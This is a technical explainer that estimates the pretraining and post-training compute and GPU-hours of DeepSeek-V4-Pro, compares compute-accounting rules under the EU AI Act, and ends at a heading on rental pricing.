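The right-hand column falls between 16,384 and 65,536 tokens because DeepSeek started selecting entries only at the longer length. The calculation for the two shorter lengths assumes that tokens attended to all the merged entries. DeepSeek calls this early stage "dense attention" but doesn't specify whether it was already merging entries. If it wasn't, the standard term would apply to that stage.

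The early stage was probably a small part of the training. For V4-Flash, the smaller model, it lasted one trillion of the 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek says only that V4-Pro's was longer. Most of the training therefore seems to have used sequences of at least 64,000 tokens. Meta, by contrast, left long sequences until the end of Llama 3.1's training. Applying the standard term to V4-Pro would multiply the estimate by six or more.

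Even the right-hand column is too high, because DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and blocked attention between them. A token near the end of a 64,000-token sequence may attend to only a few thousand tokens, all from its own document.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has a third more active parameters and V3.2 already used a form of sparse attention. This percentage converts operations in different number formats to an 8-bit equivalent, so it is not a plain count.

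### Comparing the rule with fuller counts

The rule can be compared with fuller counts for some of DeepSeek's models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the training compute per token of V2 and V3 at a sequence length of 4,096. Nvidia has published training speeds for V3 and V4-Flash in both FLOP/s and tokens per second, and dividing the first by the second gives the FLOP per token that its software counts. The V4-Flash speeds come from a test reported on Nvidia's documentation page *DeepSeek-V4*.

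| Model | Six times active parameters (billion FLOP per token) | Fuller count (billion FLOP per token) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 126 | 155 (DeepSeek) | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 222 | 250 (DeepSeek) | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 222 | 261 (Nvidia) | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78 | 91 (Nvidia) | 17% |

Attention explains most of the gap for V3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts attention at 10% to 15% of all FLOP for short sequences, and the difference between 222 billion and 250 billion FLOP per token is 11% of the larger number. Nvidia's slightly higher count probably includes the extra prediction head, since its benchmark used the 685-billion-parameter version. With DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion, V3's pretraining comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

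These counts are not exact either. Zhao and colleagues also give 394 billion FLOP per token for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is less than the 432 billion that its parameters alone should require.

For V4-Pro, adding the operations for attention and the extra prediction head to the parameter-based count gives about 322 billion FLOP per token at a sequence length of 4,096 and 351 billion at 65,536. Over 33 trillion tokens, that is 1.06 × 10²⁵ to 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each trillion tokens trained at the million-token length would add at most another 3%, but DeepSeek hasn't published how many tokens it trained at that length. The simple estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is therefore probably 10% to 20% too low. It is still better for comparing V4-Pro with other models, because most published figures use the same rule and omit the same operations.

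## Adding reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro so far cover only pretraining. Post-training adds more operations, and the 6ND rule doesn't account for all of them, because in reinforcement learning the model also generates the text it learns from.

### A formula for reinforcement learning

Each answer that the model writes during reinforcement learning is a rollout. The cost of a token in a rollout depends on what the developer does with it:

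- Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two FLOP per active parameter.
- Training on a token takes six, as in pretraining.
- If another model grades the answer, it needs a forward pass of its own, or two per token. Many methods also run the answer through a frozen earlier copy of the model, the reference model, to keep the new version from drifting too far. That takes another two.

With G tokens generated, T tokens trained on and R tokens passed through a scoring or reference model, the total is

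$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx N\,(2G + 6T + 2R)$$

If the scoring model has a different size, its own active parameter count replaces N in the last term.

Suppose a model the size of V4-Pro generates one trillion tokens and trains on all of them once:

$$(2 + 6) \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 4% of the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the 6ND rule gives for V4-Pro's pretraining. A reference pass over every token would raise the share to 5%.

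G can be much larger than T, because developers often discard rollouts that teach the model little. If the model trained on only a tenth of the trillion tokens it generated, the total would fall to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and generation would account for more than three-quarters of it. The imbalance was much greater in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the program used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it.

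G should also include text that the model reads during a rollout, such as prompts, web pages and the output of programs it runs. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, although software can often store the result so that the model doesn't have to read the same prompt twice.

Grading takes almost no compute when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. For tasks that are harder to check, DeepSeek had V4 itself grade answers against a written rubric. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the developers also applied reinforcement learning to this grading. Any reasoning the model writes while grading therefore adds to G, and also to T if the model trains on it.

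The formula leaves out attention, as 6ND does, so it can fall well short for very long rollouts.

### Distillation and synthetic data

DeepSeek combined its specialists using on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer, a teacher computes the probability of each possible next token at every position, and the student is trained to match those probabilities. If the teacher is the same size as the student, each token takes two FLOP per active parameter to generate, two for the teacher's pass and six to train the student, or ten in total. For a model with about 50 billion active parameters, half a trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

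It is better to assume that one teacher processes each token, because DeepSeek describes the student learning from whichever specialist teacher suits the task, and its software sorts the training samples by teacher. If ten of DeepSeek's teachers processed every token, the compute per token would rise from 10 FLOP per parameter to 28.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Its tokens are already counted in D, so the only addition is the compute used to generate them, which is two FLOP per active parameter of the generating model for each token. If all of the data were synthetic and each token were used once, a generator the same size as the model being trained would add a third to the training compute, and one three times as large would double it.

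In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as its pretraining, and called this a relatively extreme case. The data came from GPT-4o, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published, so even Microsoft would have had to estimate the FLOP used to generate it.

### How large post-training has become

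Post-training used to be small enough to ignore. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to the same Epoch AI article. Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1% of pretraining compute, assuming 9,000 training steps, each with 16,000 samples of 1,000 tokens.

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, changed this. Epoch AI guessed that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, an early example, used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining its base model. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the figure was about 20%. That training raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, which helps explain why developers kept spending more on it.

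A third-party web page comparing DeepSeek's models, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, puts post-training for V3.2, the model before V4, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The percentage was probably lower in FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, each FLOP takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning, so 10% of pretraining's cost would correspond to about 5% of its FLOP.

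The largest published share comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. It attributes 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That share may include further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Composer 2, built on the same base, first went through more pretraining on data weighted towards code. A company that starts from someone else's model also tends to report a high share, since it puts its whole budget into the later stages. Among models trained from scratch, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in 2025 implied that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining.

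Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The faster rate could not last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. Some experimental evidence also suggests that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. V4-Pro has more than 2,000 times as many active parameters, so the upward trend is more useful than the percentages.

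A reasonable guess is that V4-Pro's post-training took 5% to 20% as many operations as pretraining, or 0.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The percentages run from the adjusted figure for V3.2 to the figure for R1-Zero. At eight FLOP per parameter per token, a 10% share would mean about 2.5 trillion tokens generated and trained on, spread across the student and more than ten specialists. Adding the post-training range to the fuller pretraining count of 1.06 to 1.16 × 10²⁵ gives roughly 1.1 to 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

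### Which compute belongs to the model

That total includes the specialists because they were part of the process that produced the released model. Someone else might reasonably leave them out. Four documents set out rules for such cases, but the rules differ on many of these cases.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief that Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025)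 date to May 2024. Their own paper, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposes much stricter rules.

| Compute used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Exclude if other models could use the data | Not covered | Count |
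| Discarded rollouts | Probably count | Exclude if they never affect an update | Not covered | Count |
| Running a teacher during distillation | Probably count | Count | Not covered | Count |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Exclude | Exclude if it stays frozen afterwards | Not covered | Count |
| Training models that are later merged | Count | Count, with any shared base counted once | Count if the developer then trains the combination | Count |
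| Abandoned branches | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Leeway | 30% error | Omissions of up to 20% in total | Approximations of up to 5% in total | Reasonable, documented estimates |

The entries marked "probably" are interpretations. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and its list of exceptions mentions training a teacher model but not running one.

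In the Commission's example of rejected samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. By the same reasoning, discarded rollouts would also count. Erben and colleagues instead count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their test includes rollouts that the model trains on and excludes those that the software discards unused.

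Erben and colleagues would also leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to text written by people, which a developer can use to train any number of models, and argue that auditors would struggle to tell which text is synthetic or which model wrote it. They also don't want the rules to favour companies that buy synthetic data over those that generate it. These are good practical objections, but the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute, so the Commission could hardly exclude it altogether. It exempts only publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This creates an odd incentive to publish synthetic datasets, since a developer could lower its count by doing so.

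Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, because any exempt activity gives developers a place to hide compute. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3, which did not include the cost of training R1. The example is slightly unfair, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the figure left out only R1's additional training.

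They would exempt two things: open resources that a developer gets for free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society. The first exemption would not cover anything the same developer had released recently, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model and leave its compute out of the final count.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes abandoned branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the discarded versions are part of how they found it. Both points are accurate, but the Forum's rule is more useful for comparing finished models, while counting the discarded versions comes closer to what the project cost.

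The rule on teachers matters most for V4-Pro. V3.2 had a reinforcement learning stage near the end of its training. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with distillation from specialist models, so the reinforcement learning it describes took place in the specialists. Under the Commission's rules the specialists are "parent models", and their training does not count. It would have counted in full if DeepSeek had combined the specialists by averaging their weights instead. DeepSeek says it chose distillation because merging weights often makes a model worse.

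This exemption is hard to justify if the count is meant to predict what a model can do. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Erben and colleagues argue for leaving such compute out because nobody knows how to calculate what share of a teacher's compute to attribute to the student. That is true, but counting none of it is also an assumption, and probably a worse one than counting all of it when the student was trained by ten specialists.

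Composer 2.5 raises a similar problem because, according to Cursor, it is built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. The European Commission counts the compute behind weights that a developer builds on, so Kimi's training is part of Composer's total. Casper and colleagues would exempt Kimi's training as a free, open resource, which would reduce the total by 15%. The Commission also explains, in a separate Q&A, that a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's additional training used more than five times as much compute as Kimi's original training.

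### V4-Pro and the EU threshold

These choices can have legal consequences. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open models above the threshold lose any exemptions from documentation requirements. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

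The 6ND estimate for V4-Pro's pretraining is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3%, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, below the threshold. At eight FLOP per parameter per token, about 760 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would close the gap. That is just over 2% of the number of pretraining tokens.

DeepSeek has not published its post-training token counts, so this example uses invented numbers. The specialists together generate and train on one trillion tokens (3.9 × 10²³ FLOP), the student goes through half a trillion tokens of distillation (2.5 × 10²³ FLOP), and a private model of the same size writes one trillion tokens of synthetic data (1.0 × 10²³ FLOP).

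| Rules | Added to pretraining | Total (10²⁴ FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Distillation, synthetic data | 10.05 | Above |
| Erben and colleagues | Distillation | 9.95 | Below |
| Frontier Model Forum | Distillation at most | 9.70 to 9.95 | Below |
| Casper and colleagues | All three | 10.44 | Above |

The Commission's total is less than half a percent above the threshold, but rounding V4-Pro's pretraining data to 33 trillion tokens could alone move the result by 1.5% in either direction, so an estimator who stopped here could not tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

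6ND leaves out the operations in the extra prediction head and in attention. Including the prediction head alone brings V4-Pro's pretraining to 1.00 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if every document were only 2,000 tokens long, attention would add about 4% more, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. V4-Pro therefore probably crossed the threshold in pretraining, whichever rules apply to its post-training. DeepSeek has since trained the model further for the August release.

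The Commission's annex offers six times parameters times tokens (6ND) as an approximation only for some large dense models. V4-Pro is not dense, so the annex's more general method applies, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each one. The annex also seems to define "large" incorrectly. A dense model qualifies if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the context length, which is true of practically every language model. The condition in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which the annex cites, applies to the model's width instead. Read literally, the annex would allow 6ND even for a small model trained on very long texts, where attention can take more operations than the parameters do.

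The 30% tolerance doesn't settle the matter either. Providers may use any method they judge to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. A report of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would be accurate enough if the true figure were anywhere up to 1.26 × 10²⁵, which covers even the highest pretraining count. But the tolerance applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold. With a 30% error, any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ could be on the wrong side of the threshold. A provider that knew its method left out attention, which can only add to the total, would have trouble presenting a result just under the threshold as its best judgement.

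Erben and colleagues propose requiring two estimates, one from the model's design and one from chip usage, and taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product) to reduce dependence on either method. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Their design-based formula, 6ND with active parameters, puts V4-Pro below the threshold. If the chip-based estimate were 1.4 times the design-based one, the mean would be 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. They also recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they expect the present one to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. V4-Pro would be far below the higher threshold under any of the four sets of rules.

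## Turning operations into GPU-hours

Converting DeepSeek-V4-Pro's FLOP count into GPU-hours requires a peak rate and a utilization. The chip maker's datasheet gives the peak rate. Utilization has to come from other training runs, because DeepSeek has published neither V4-Pro's training speed nor its GPU-hours. Each utilization figure is a share of a specific peak rate, so applying it to a different peak rate can easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

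### Reading a chip's specification

A chip's datasheet lists speeds for several number formats. Nvidia's H100, for example, does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) as in 16-bit (BF16 or FP16). The right rate is the one for the format the chips used to multiply matrices during training, which may differ from the format of the released files. V4-Pro's files store the experts as 4-bit numbers, but according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the training software converted these back to 8 bits before using them, so a 4-bit peak rate would be wrong for this model.

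Many of Nvidia's figures assume sparsity. Its recent chips can skip half of the multiplications if two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles the stated rate. Developers normally train language models with dense matrices, which lack this pattern, so an estimator needs the dense rate. Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2023) lists a 16-bit rate of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), with the footnote "With sparsity". Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university computing service that runs H100s, notes that the values without sparsity are half as high, so the dense rate is about 989. Using the sparse rate by mistake is hard to spot, because 1,979 is also the correct dense rate for 8-bit arithmetic.

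One chip name can cover several boards. The H100 SXM module draws up to 700 watts, while the H100 PCIe card draws up to 350 watts and has a dense 16-bit rate of only 756 teraFLOP/s. The 2023 datasheet also lists a preliminary 16-bit rate of 3,958 teraFLOP/s for two H100 NVL cards together. Nvidia's current product page gives 1,671 for a single card. Both NVL figures assume sparsity, so the dense rate of one card is about 835.

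DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu say it has the same peak rate as the H100 but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth. The H100's entry in a table of peak rates therefore also applies to the H800, but the H800's utilization is likely to be lower.

For newer chips, Nvidia often publishes totals for a whole system. Its page on HGX boards lists 36 petaFLOP/s (36,000 teraFLOP/s) for eight B200s in 16-bit formats, with sparsity. Dividing by eight chips, and then by two to remove the sparsity, gives a dense rate of 2,250 teraFLOP/s per chip. For a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, Nvidia lists 360 petaFLOP/s, and dividing by 72 and then by two gives 2,500 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The table shows dense rates for one GPU, in teraFLOP/s.

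| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM and H800 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 1,513 | – |
| B200 on an HGX board | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| B300 on an HGX board | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The B200 and B300 each appear twice because Nvidia rates the same generation of GPU about 11% higher in its racks than on its HGX boards.

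Even the labels need checking. Nvidia's page for the DGX GB300, a packaged version of the same rack, labels the 8-bit total of 720 petaFLOP/s "Without sparsity". That would mean 10,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU, more than twice the dense rate of a B300 on an HGX board. The label is almost certainly wrong, so the table uses half the listed figure.

The HGX page also lists dense 16-bit figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, but figures that assume sparsity for the B200 and B300. Eight Rubin chips deliver 32 dense petaFLOP/s and eight B300s deliver 18, but the B300s look faster on the page because their total is listed as 36.

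Denain and Wu seem to have mixed up two boards in their analysis. For models trained in 16-bit formats, they use a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is the SXM module's rate. For models trained in 8-bit, they use 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which is exactly the PCIe card's dense rate. The SXM module's dense 8-bit rate is 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so at a given utilization the lower figure overstates GPU-hours, and therefore cost, by 31%. This probably has little effect on their conclusions, because only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit training, and the range they assume for utilization is wider than the error.

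### Three measures of utilization

MaxText's *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for Google's open-source training software, shows how to calculate MFU from the number of tokens a model processes per second. For one chip,

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak rate}}$$

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group. The dense 32-billion-parameter model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.76 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 38% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The developers report a higher MFU, 41%, probably because they also count attention operations.

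Two developers with identical training speeds can therefore report different MFUs. MaxText used to count the full attention term, but later switched to counting half of it for causal attention. MaxText's rough figures put attention at about 10% of all operations at a sequence length of 8,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. The old method would have raised the reported MFU only slightly for short sequences, but could have nearly doubled it for the longest ones.

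Hardware utilization also includes the operations that chips repeat when they recompute activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) to save memory. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass for each token, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND. Hardware utilization is then a third higher than MFU, so a run with an MFU of 35% would have a hardware utilization of 47%. Dividing 6ND by 47% instead of 35% would underestimate the GPU-hours by a quarter.

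Whole-run utilization is the number of operations the training required, divided by the number the chips could have performed in all the hours the run occupied them, including time lost to crashes, restarts and idling. A cost estimate needs this measure because a developer pays for chips whether or not they are working. Most developers report only an MFU, which they usually measure while training is running normally. GPU-hours calculated from that figure are a minimum, because they leave out the lost time.

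### What keeps chips below their peak

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers spread it over many, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results and gradients. Mixture-of-experts models require more communication because the software must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results.

DeepSeek calculated how fast the links between chips need to be for V4-Pro. Sending one token to one expert and back transfers 3h bytes, where h is the hidden size, and the expert's computation takes 6hd FLOP, where d is the expert width of 3,072. The chip therefore does 2d, or 6,144, FLOP per byte transferred. An H100 running at its full 8-bit rate would need a link of about 320 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lists 900 gigabytes per second for the connections between H100 SXM modules in a server, but connections between servers are much slower. The required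 link speed is proportional to the chip's actual computing speed, so at 35% of the 16-bit peak it would be about 56 gigabytes per second.

DeepSeek found that communication takes less time than computation in each of V4's expert layers, so the software can hide the communication time by doing both at once. But Tao, Bhagia and colleagues rebuilt the Allen Institute's training software for mixture-of-experts models and found that overlapping the two can slow them down by more than it saves (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). DeepSeek also reports that running computation, memory and network at full load pushes chips to their power limit, which forces them to slow down.

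Moving numbers in and out of a chip's memory also takes time, and some steps do very little arithmetic on each number they move. For example, V4's unusual connections between layers account for less than 1% of its active parameters, but they added 6.7% to the time of a training stage even after DeepSeek optimized them heavily.

Recomputing activations saves memory but slows training. In a controlled test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every block of the model cut activation memory by nearly two-thirds and peak memory by about a quarter. It also reduced training speed by about a fifth, close to the quarter expected from an increase in operations from 6ND to 8ND. DeepSeek recomputed only selected results in V4 and avoided repeating the compute-intensive operations, so 8ND would be too high for V4-Pro.

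Mixture-of-experts models train more slowly than their FLOP count suggests. In Tao and colleagues' early tests, adding experts reduced training speed even though the work per token hardly changed, because the chips still had to store every expert, synchronize its gradients and update its weights. Routing is also uneven, so other chips can sit idle while a chip that holds a popular expert finishes its work. Developers add a penalty to the training loss to balance the load, but Tao and colleagues found that the router can lower the penalty while the imbalance gets worse, a failure they call "Token Gerrymandering".

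Redesigned software reached 858 teraFLOP/s of useful work per chip while training a 1.2-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic on 512 B300s. That is 38% of the chip's dense 16-bit peak, or 19% of its 8-bit peak. This measured speed excludes time lost to failures over a long run.

Hardware failures are common in large clusters, and one broken chip can stop a job that uses thousands. The developers then have to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. The final reinforcement learning run for the first release of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems.

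### Recovering utilization from published hours

When a developer publishes both the number of tokens and the GPU-hours, an estimator can calculate whole-run utilization directly. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train:

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{(30.84 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14})} \approx 35\%$$

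Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a paper on the efficiency of small models that learn from larger ones, uses this range to convert FLOP to GPU-hours. For Llama, the range would give about 10% to 20% fewer GPU-hours than Meta's total.

Olmo 3's main pretraining stage processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, a total of 977,000 GPU-hours. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the same work would have taken 779,000 GPU-hours. About a fifth of the chip time therefore went to crashes, restarts and other periods when training ran below full speed. Utilization is 38% when calculated from the reported speed, but 30% when this lost time is included.

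DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours for V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's cost for V3, which Ettinger and colleagues quote as $5.576 million, provides a rough check. At the $2 per hour DeepSeek assumed, that is 2.788 million hours for the whole run. Pretraining would then be 96% of the total, which is plausible for a model with little post-training.

| Run | Operations (6ND) | GPU-hours | Share of dense 16-bit peak |
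|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million (H100) | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.664 million (H800) | 35% |
| Olmo 3 32B, main pretraining stage | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 0.977 million (H100) | 30% |

V3's 35% utilization isn't directly comparable to Llama's, because DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit. Measured against the H800's 8-bit peak, V3's utilization was only 17%. Some operations stayed in more precise formats, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time chips spend waiting for one another. If matrix multiplications took up half of a 16-bit run, doubling their speed would shorten the run by only a quarter. Training in 8-bit can save somewhat more than that, because 8-bit numbers also take less time to move.

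The 17% and the 35% describe the same run, and each gives the right number of hours when used with its own peak rate. The 16-bit percentage is more convenient for comparing models, but a model trained in 8-bit can reach a higher percentage on that scale than one trained in 16-bit.

All three runs are at or near the bottom of the 30% to 50% range that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. This may be partly because many of the figures available for setting such a range are MFUs. On the 16-bit scale, V3 is at the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume. They set their range lower because the H800 has slower memory and links.

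Utilization has improved slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year in Epoch AI's sample of 22 models, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Over the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, that rate would raise utilization from 35% to about 40%, but the interval also allows for no improvement.

Smaller projects can have a far lower MFU. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, gives about 8% for the middle stage of training and attributes this to the way the software processed and masked the data. Published GPU-hours also need checking. The same report lists about 2,000 GPU-hours for a long-context stage that took 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, but 512 GPUs running for all 20 hours would total 10,240 GPU-hours. The two figures agree only if most of those GPUs were in use for a small part of the time.

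### Why reinforcement learning takes more chip time

In reinforcement learning, the model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the active weights from memory and does only two operations per weight. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and do 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. To use all of that computing capacity, it has to do about 590 operations for every byte it reads. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, so the chip would need to work on about 295 answers at once.

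A mixture-of-experts model has to generate many more answers at once, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In V4-Pro, each token uses 6 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, so an average expert receives one token in 64. The group of chips that shares those experts would have to generate about 19,000 answers at once to give each expert enough tokens. DeepSeek used 4-bit weights for generation, which halves the bytes to read and lowers this to about 9,500.

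The answers also differ in length. Once the short ones are finished, the chips work on a few long ones, with most of their capacity idle. DeepSeek's software for overlapping communication and computation ran such cases up to 1.96 times as fast as its baseline, which suggests how much of the chips' time had been wasted.

DeepSeek's cluster can also interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. To avoid losing work, the software saves every token as soon as the model generates it. After a hardware failure, the model has to process the saved tokens again but doesn't have to regenerate them.

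Published utilization figures for this stage are rare. EngGPT2's post-training, which included fine-tuning, took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 4,000 GPU-hours. That is 25 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 8% of the 312 teraFLOP/s peak of the A100, the chip used in its pretraining. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their analysis but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail. Using the appendix's range would at least double the estimated GPU-hours.

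To see why the average is so low, suppose chips reach 3% utilization when generating and 30% when training. Generation accounts for two of the eight FLOP per parameter that each token needs, or a quarter of the operations, but it takes 77% of the time, so average utilization is about 9%.

### GPU-hours for V4-Pro

If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on H800s and used them as efficiently as it did for V3, the pretraining took

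$$\frac{9.7 \times 10^{24}}{(9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.35 \times 3{,}600} \approx 7.8 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

This is just under three times V3's total. Although V4-Pro's training used 8-bit arithmetic, the 35% does not apply to the H800's 8-bit peak, which corresponds to 17%. Combining the 8-bit peak with 35% would give 3.9 million GPU-hours, half the correct result.

The choice of FLOP count matters less, as long as the utilization figure uses the same kind of count. The fuller count for V4-Pro, which includes attention and the extra prediction head, is 1.06 to 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using DeepSeek's own count for V3, 250 billion FLOP per token, raises V3's utilization to 39%. At that utilization, the fuller count gives 7.6 to 8.4 million GPU-hours for V4-Pro.

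V4-Pro's utilization could be lower than V3's because the model has more than twice as many total parameters to store and synchronize, and its connections between layers add time. But DeepSeek also improved the software that hides communication, which would raise utilization. Because utilization is uncertain, the table gives the result for several values, with the 35% row as a central estimate.

| Chip | Useful speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | GPU-hours for pretraining |
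|---|---|---|
| H800 at 25% of 16-bit peak | 247 | 10.9 million |
| H800 at 35% | 346 | 7.8 million |
| H800 at 40% | 396 | 6.8 million |
| B300 at the speed Tao and colleagues measured | 858 | 3.1 million |

The table includes a B300 row because GPU-hours on different chips are not interchangeable. Its figure leaves out lost time. If a fifth of the chip time went to failures and restarts, as in Olmo 3's pretraining, the figure would rise to 3.9 million GPU-hours. Any training on Huawei's chips would need its own peak rate and utilization.

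On the cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, pretraining would have taken 54 days for V3 and about 158 days for V4-Pro. More than five months is a long time for one pretraining run, so DeepSeek probably used a larger cluster for V4-Pro.

If post-training took 10% as many operations as pretraining and ran at 10% of the H800's 16-bit peak, it needed another 2.7 million GPU-hours, for a total of about 10.5 million. If it took 5% to 20% as many operations as pretraining, it would need 1.4 to 5.4 million GPU-hours at the same utilization, or twice that at 5% utilization.

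## Pricing the GPU-hours at rental rates

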